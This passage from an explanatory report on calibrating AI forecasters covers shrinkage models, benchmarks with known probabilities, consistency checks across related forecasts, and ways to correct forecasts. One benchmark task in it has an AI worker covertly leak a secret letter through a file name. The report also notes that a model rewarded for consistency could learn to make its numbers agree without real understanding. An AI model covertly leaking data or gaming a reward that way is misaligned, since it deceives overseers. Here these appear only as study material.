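Le's hierarchical model applies this idea to all 216 slopes at once. It treats each slope as the combined effect of horizon, subject and trade size plus measurement noise, and it takes the amount of noise from standard errors clustered by event group. It also estimates τ, the spread of the true slopes, from the data. The model shrinks the difference between politics and the average by about a third. Weather and entertainment slopes also move toward the average but remain clearly below it, while sports, crypto and finance become indistinguishable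 from it. An analyst of AI forecasts with a few hundred questions per subject should expect stronger shrinkage, because Le had tens of millions of trades.

### Questions with known probabilities

Some tests ask about events whose probabilities are known exactly, which avoids the wait for outcomes and the noise in them. *Intern-Decision* (2026) uses 24 kinds of chance process, including dice and the Monty Hall problem. A program calculates the exact probabilities, which the model isn't given. Such a test can easily include longshots, such as two dice both showing six, which has a 1 in 36 (2.8%) chance. But a model can calculate these answers too, so a correct 2.8% doesn't show that it would recognize a political event with the same chance.

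ProbabilityBench comes closer to forecasting. Dai and colleagues wrote computer programs that generate peer-review decisions, company defaults and information leaks, each described in a short memo. In the third set, an AI worker may have leaked a secret letter by placing it at a fixed position in a file name. It does so half the time, and otherwise every letter in the name is random. The memo narrows the secret letter down to a range of m letters. If the letter at the fixed position is in that range, the chance of a leak follows from two facts:

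- With a leak, the letter is always in the range.
- Without a leak, it is in the range with a chance of m / 26.

The odds are therefore 26 to m, so the probability of a leak is 26 / (26 + m), which is 87% for a range of four letters. It is zero if the letter is outside the range. The fixed position isn't in the memo, so the model has to learn it from earlier cases with known outcomes.

Because the true probability is known, Dai and colleagues can calculate each forecast's added log loss without drawing any outcomes. They tested how this loss changes as the prompt includes more resolved examples, which is a small version of learning from outcomes. In the peer-review task, going from no examples to 50 lowered the average loss of Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, from 0.248 to 0.203, but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. For a paper with a 24% chance of acceptance,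 Luna's losses correspond to forecasts of 55% and 68%.

The added loss doesn't show the direction of an error, but an analyst could find it from the data by regressing the logit of the true probability on the logit of the forecast. This would give the recalibration slope without noise from outcomes. However, a slope measured on artificial memos may not apply to news events, which a model judges from different evidence.

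### Sums, complements and conjunctions

Forecasts of related events must be consistent with each other, and developers can check this without knowing the outcomes or the true probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) defines ten such checks. Developers can already use its 3,000 sets of linked questions, which resolve in 2028.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) shows how large the inconsistencies can be when each question goes into a separate chat. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. It gave Russia a higher chance of controlling at least 75% of the Donbas region by a certain date than of controlling at least 70%. It gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but 10% when the question was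 worded as a death toll in "four figures". That change in wording shifted the forecast for a longshot by more than the favorite-longshot bias does in most markets.

Asking each question in a separate chat matters because a model that sees all the questions together can make its probabilities add up. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, most models did very well on checks involving mutually exclusive outcomes and chains of events where one implies the next, but those checks compare outcomes within a single forecasting event.

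**Exclusive outcomes.** If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities should add up to 100%. When there are many outcomes, compression makes the sum too large and overly extreme forecasts make it too small, so the sum immediately shows the direction of the error. Suppose an election has one candidate with a 55% chance and nine with 5% each. A forecaster whose recalibration slope is 1.2 would state about 54% for the first and 7.9% for each of the others, which adds up to 125%. With a slope of 0.8, the forecasts are too extreme and add up to 78%.

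A general tendency to answer yes would also push the sum above 100%, and the next check separates the two.

**Complements.** The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Pure compression preserves this sum because it moves 5% and 95% toward the middle by the same amount. A tendency to answer yes raises both forecasts, which pushes the sum above 100%. If a forecaster's probabilities add up to 100% for complements but to more than 100% across long lists of outcomes, the forecaster is probably compressed.

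Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran both checks on Jev, using 160 items that each had three possible labels. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, so it gave each label an average of 38% instead of 33.3%. Its probabilities for a label and its negation added up to 1.054 on average. Compression alone would have lowered the average for the negations to 62%, but the two sums imply about 67%, close to the correct 66.7%. Jev thus mostly overestimates the probability that a particular label applies, and correcting this error as compression would make its probabilities for the negations less accurate.

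Random variation makes a model's probabilities fail to add up even if the model has no systematic error. Li and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by asking Jev every question twice and comparing the answers. Jev's violations were about five times as large as random variation alone would produce. The results also depend on how the probability is obtained from the model. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, the sum of the probabilities for complementary outcomes differed from 100% by an average of 29 percentage points when Li and colleagues used the model's internal probability of answering yes, and by 12 points when the model wrote a probability. An analyst should therefore test the same output that users will see.

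Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that noise and systematic error affect the two checks differently. Their GPT-5.1 forecaster's probabilities should have summed to 100%, but the root-mean-square error was about 22 percentage points on complements and 47 on lists of exclusive outcomes. Averaging ten runs removed most of the squared error on complements but only 21% of it on lists. Averaging would have removed 90% of the squared error if it came from independent noise, so most of the error on lists must be systematic, as compression or a tendency to answer yes would predict. Yuan and colleagues report only squared errors, which don't show whether the sums were too high or too low. The average sum would show this.

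**Conjunctions.** The probability that two events both happen should equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Multiplying their separate probabilities is correct only if the events are independent. This test is the forecasting version of Snowberg and Wolfers' test with exactas.

The choice of events determines how much this check can reveal. Take the same forecaster with a slope of 1.2:

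| Steps | True chance of all | Product of its forecasts | Its direct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, then 12.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Five steps of 90% each | 59% | 48% | 58% |

With two unlikely steps, the product of the step forecasts and the direct forecast of the whole chain are both too high and differ by only half a point, which noise would hide. With five likely steps, they differ by ten points, because the forecaster understates each step's probability and the errors multiply. A test for compression should therefore include long chains of likely events, such as the stages a bill must pass to become law.

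Paleka and colleagues measure violations of all ten checks on one scale, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. For an event with forecast f and its opposite with forecast g, the profit is

−2 · ln(√(f · (1 − g)) + √((1 − f) · g))

"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" tests whether the forecasts for an event and its complement add up to 100%. It measures inconsistency by the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee by betting against the two forecasts, and counts a violation when this reaches 0.01. Forecasts of 50% and 60% reach that threshold with a sum ten points too high. Near 0% and 100% a smaller gap is enough, so forecasts of 1% and 96% also reach it, though their sum is only three points too low. This makes the measure suitable for longshots, but it ignores the direction of the violation, so the analyst also needs to record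 how far each sum is above or below 100%.

### Coherent forecasts can be wrong

A forecaster can pass these checks and still be inaccurate. As Paleka and colleagues note, answering 50% to every question satisfies the check on complements and several others. With three mutually exclusive outcomes, a forecaster that always gives each outcome a probability of 1/3 and its opposite 2/3 passes every check on sums and complements, whatever the evidence.

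Better forecasters tend to be more consistent. Among the models Paleka and colleagues tested in 2024, the correlation between violations of the conjunction rule and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For violations of the complement rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 respectively, so that check was a poor guide to accuracy. They tested few models, and more capable models may be better at both forecasting and staying consistent.

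Making forecasts consistent has a limited effect on accuracy. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which can't both be right. The smallest change that makes them consistent sets both to 45%. This can't raise the total squared error over the two questions, because every possible pair of outcomes is consistent. If the candidate wins by 3%, for example, the total falls from 0.61 to 0.505. But the change can make one of the forecasts worse. If the true chances were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right before the change and is too high after it.

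Yuan and colleagues compared several repairs on ForecastBench questions:

| Repair | Sums and orderings | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that removes every violation | Fully consistent | 2.8% better |
| GPT-5.1 revises the forecasts together | Fully consistent | 4.0% worse |
| Trained model reads the reasoning behind each forecast | Mostly consistent | 9.3% better |
| Same model, trained without a reward for consistency | Less consistent | 9.7% better |

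GPT-5.1 satisfied every constraint but became less accurate. The last two rows don't differ significantly in accuracy, so the gain didn't come from the reward for consistency. Without access to the reasoning, the trained model's improvement fell to 2.7%. A developer can use consistency to find errors, but rewarding it directly would teach a model to make its numbers agree, which it can do without learning anything about the events.

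### Correcting forecasts and checking the correction

The simplest way to correct an error that a test finds is to adjust the forecasts without changing the forecaster. The analyst replaces each new forecast p with the probability whose logit is a + b · logit(p), after fitting a and b on earlier questions. The analyst must score the correction on later questions, because adding parameters never worsens the fit to the data used to fit them.

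Qiu and Qiu tried this on Polymarket's temperature markets. They fitted the correction on 1,585 events up to the end of May 2026, chose among settings on 294 events in June and ran the final test on 310 events in July. They used a flexible curve instead of a straight line on the logit scale so that the correction could adjust low, middle and high prices separately. On the July events, the average log loss improved from 1.4450 to 1.4445. The intervals for this change and for the changes in their two other scores all included zero.

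Some favorites were overpriced by about 10 percentage points, but few prices were affected. A 10-point error in one contract adds about 0.01 to its event's Brier score, which averaged 0.70, and most events had no such contract. The correction formula also has no term for the time left before the temperature peak, although the errors changed with it. A correction aimed only at high prices in the last 12 hours might have worked better, but 310 events are too few to test it well.

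A correction can also fail because the error changes over time. The Kalshi regressions for 2024 and 2025 allow a rough check of what would happen if someone fitted the correction in one year and applied it in the next:

| Price | Corrected with the 2024 line | Win rate on the 2025 line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| 50 cents | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| 90 cents | 92.5% | 90.0% |

The correction would have worked well for cheap contracts. For contracts at 90 cents, where the 2025 line implies that the market price was almost exactly right, it would have added an error of 2.5 points. The 2025 coefficients are uncertain, so this comparison illustrates the risk but does not measure it precisely.

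A correction is less reliable when applied to a subject it wasn't fitted to. When Le predicted the slope for one combination of subject, horizon and trade size from the other 215, the model explained 71.5% of the variation. But when Le left out a whole subject, the model predicted that subject's slopes poorly. A correction fitted to sports and politics is therefore of little use for adjusting forecasts of epidemics.

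AI forecasters themselves also change. Multiplying logits by √3 improved one system in 2025 but made Yuan and colleagues' newer system worse. A developer who retrains a model, changes its search tool or averages more runs needs to estimate the correction again. If only a few hundred questions have resolved since the change, shrinking b toward 1 limits the damage from a bad estimate.

Some corrections carry over to later questions. Yuan and colleagues trained the model that reads the forecasters' reasoning on ForecastBench questions released up to February 2026, chose its final version on questions from March and April, and tested it on questions from May to July. The 9.3% improvement comes from that last set. Unlike a fixed curve, this model can treat two forecasts of 70% differently when one rests on weaker evidence.
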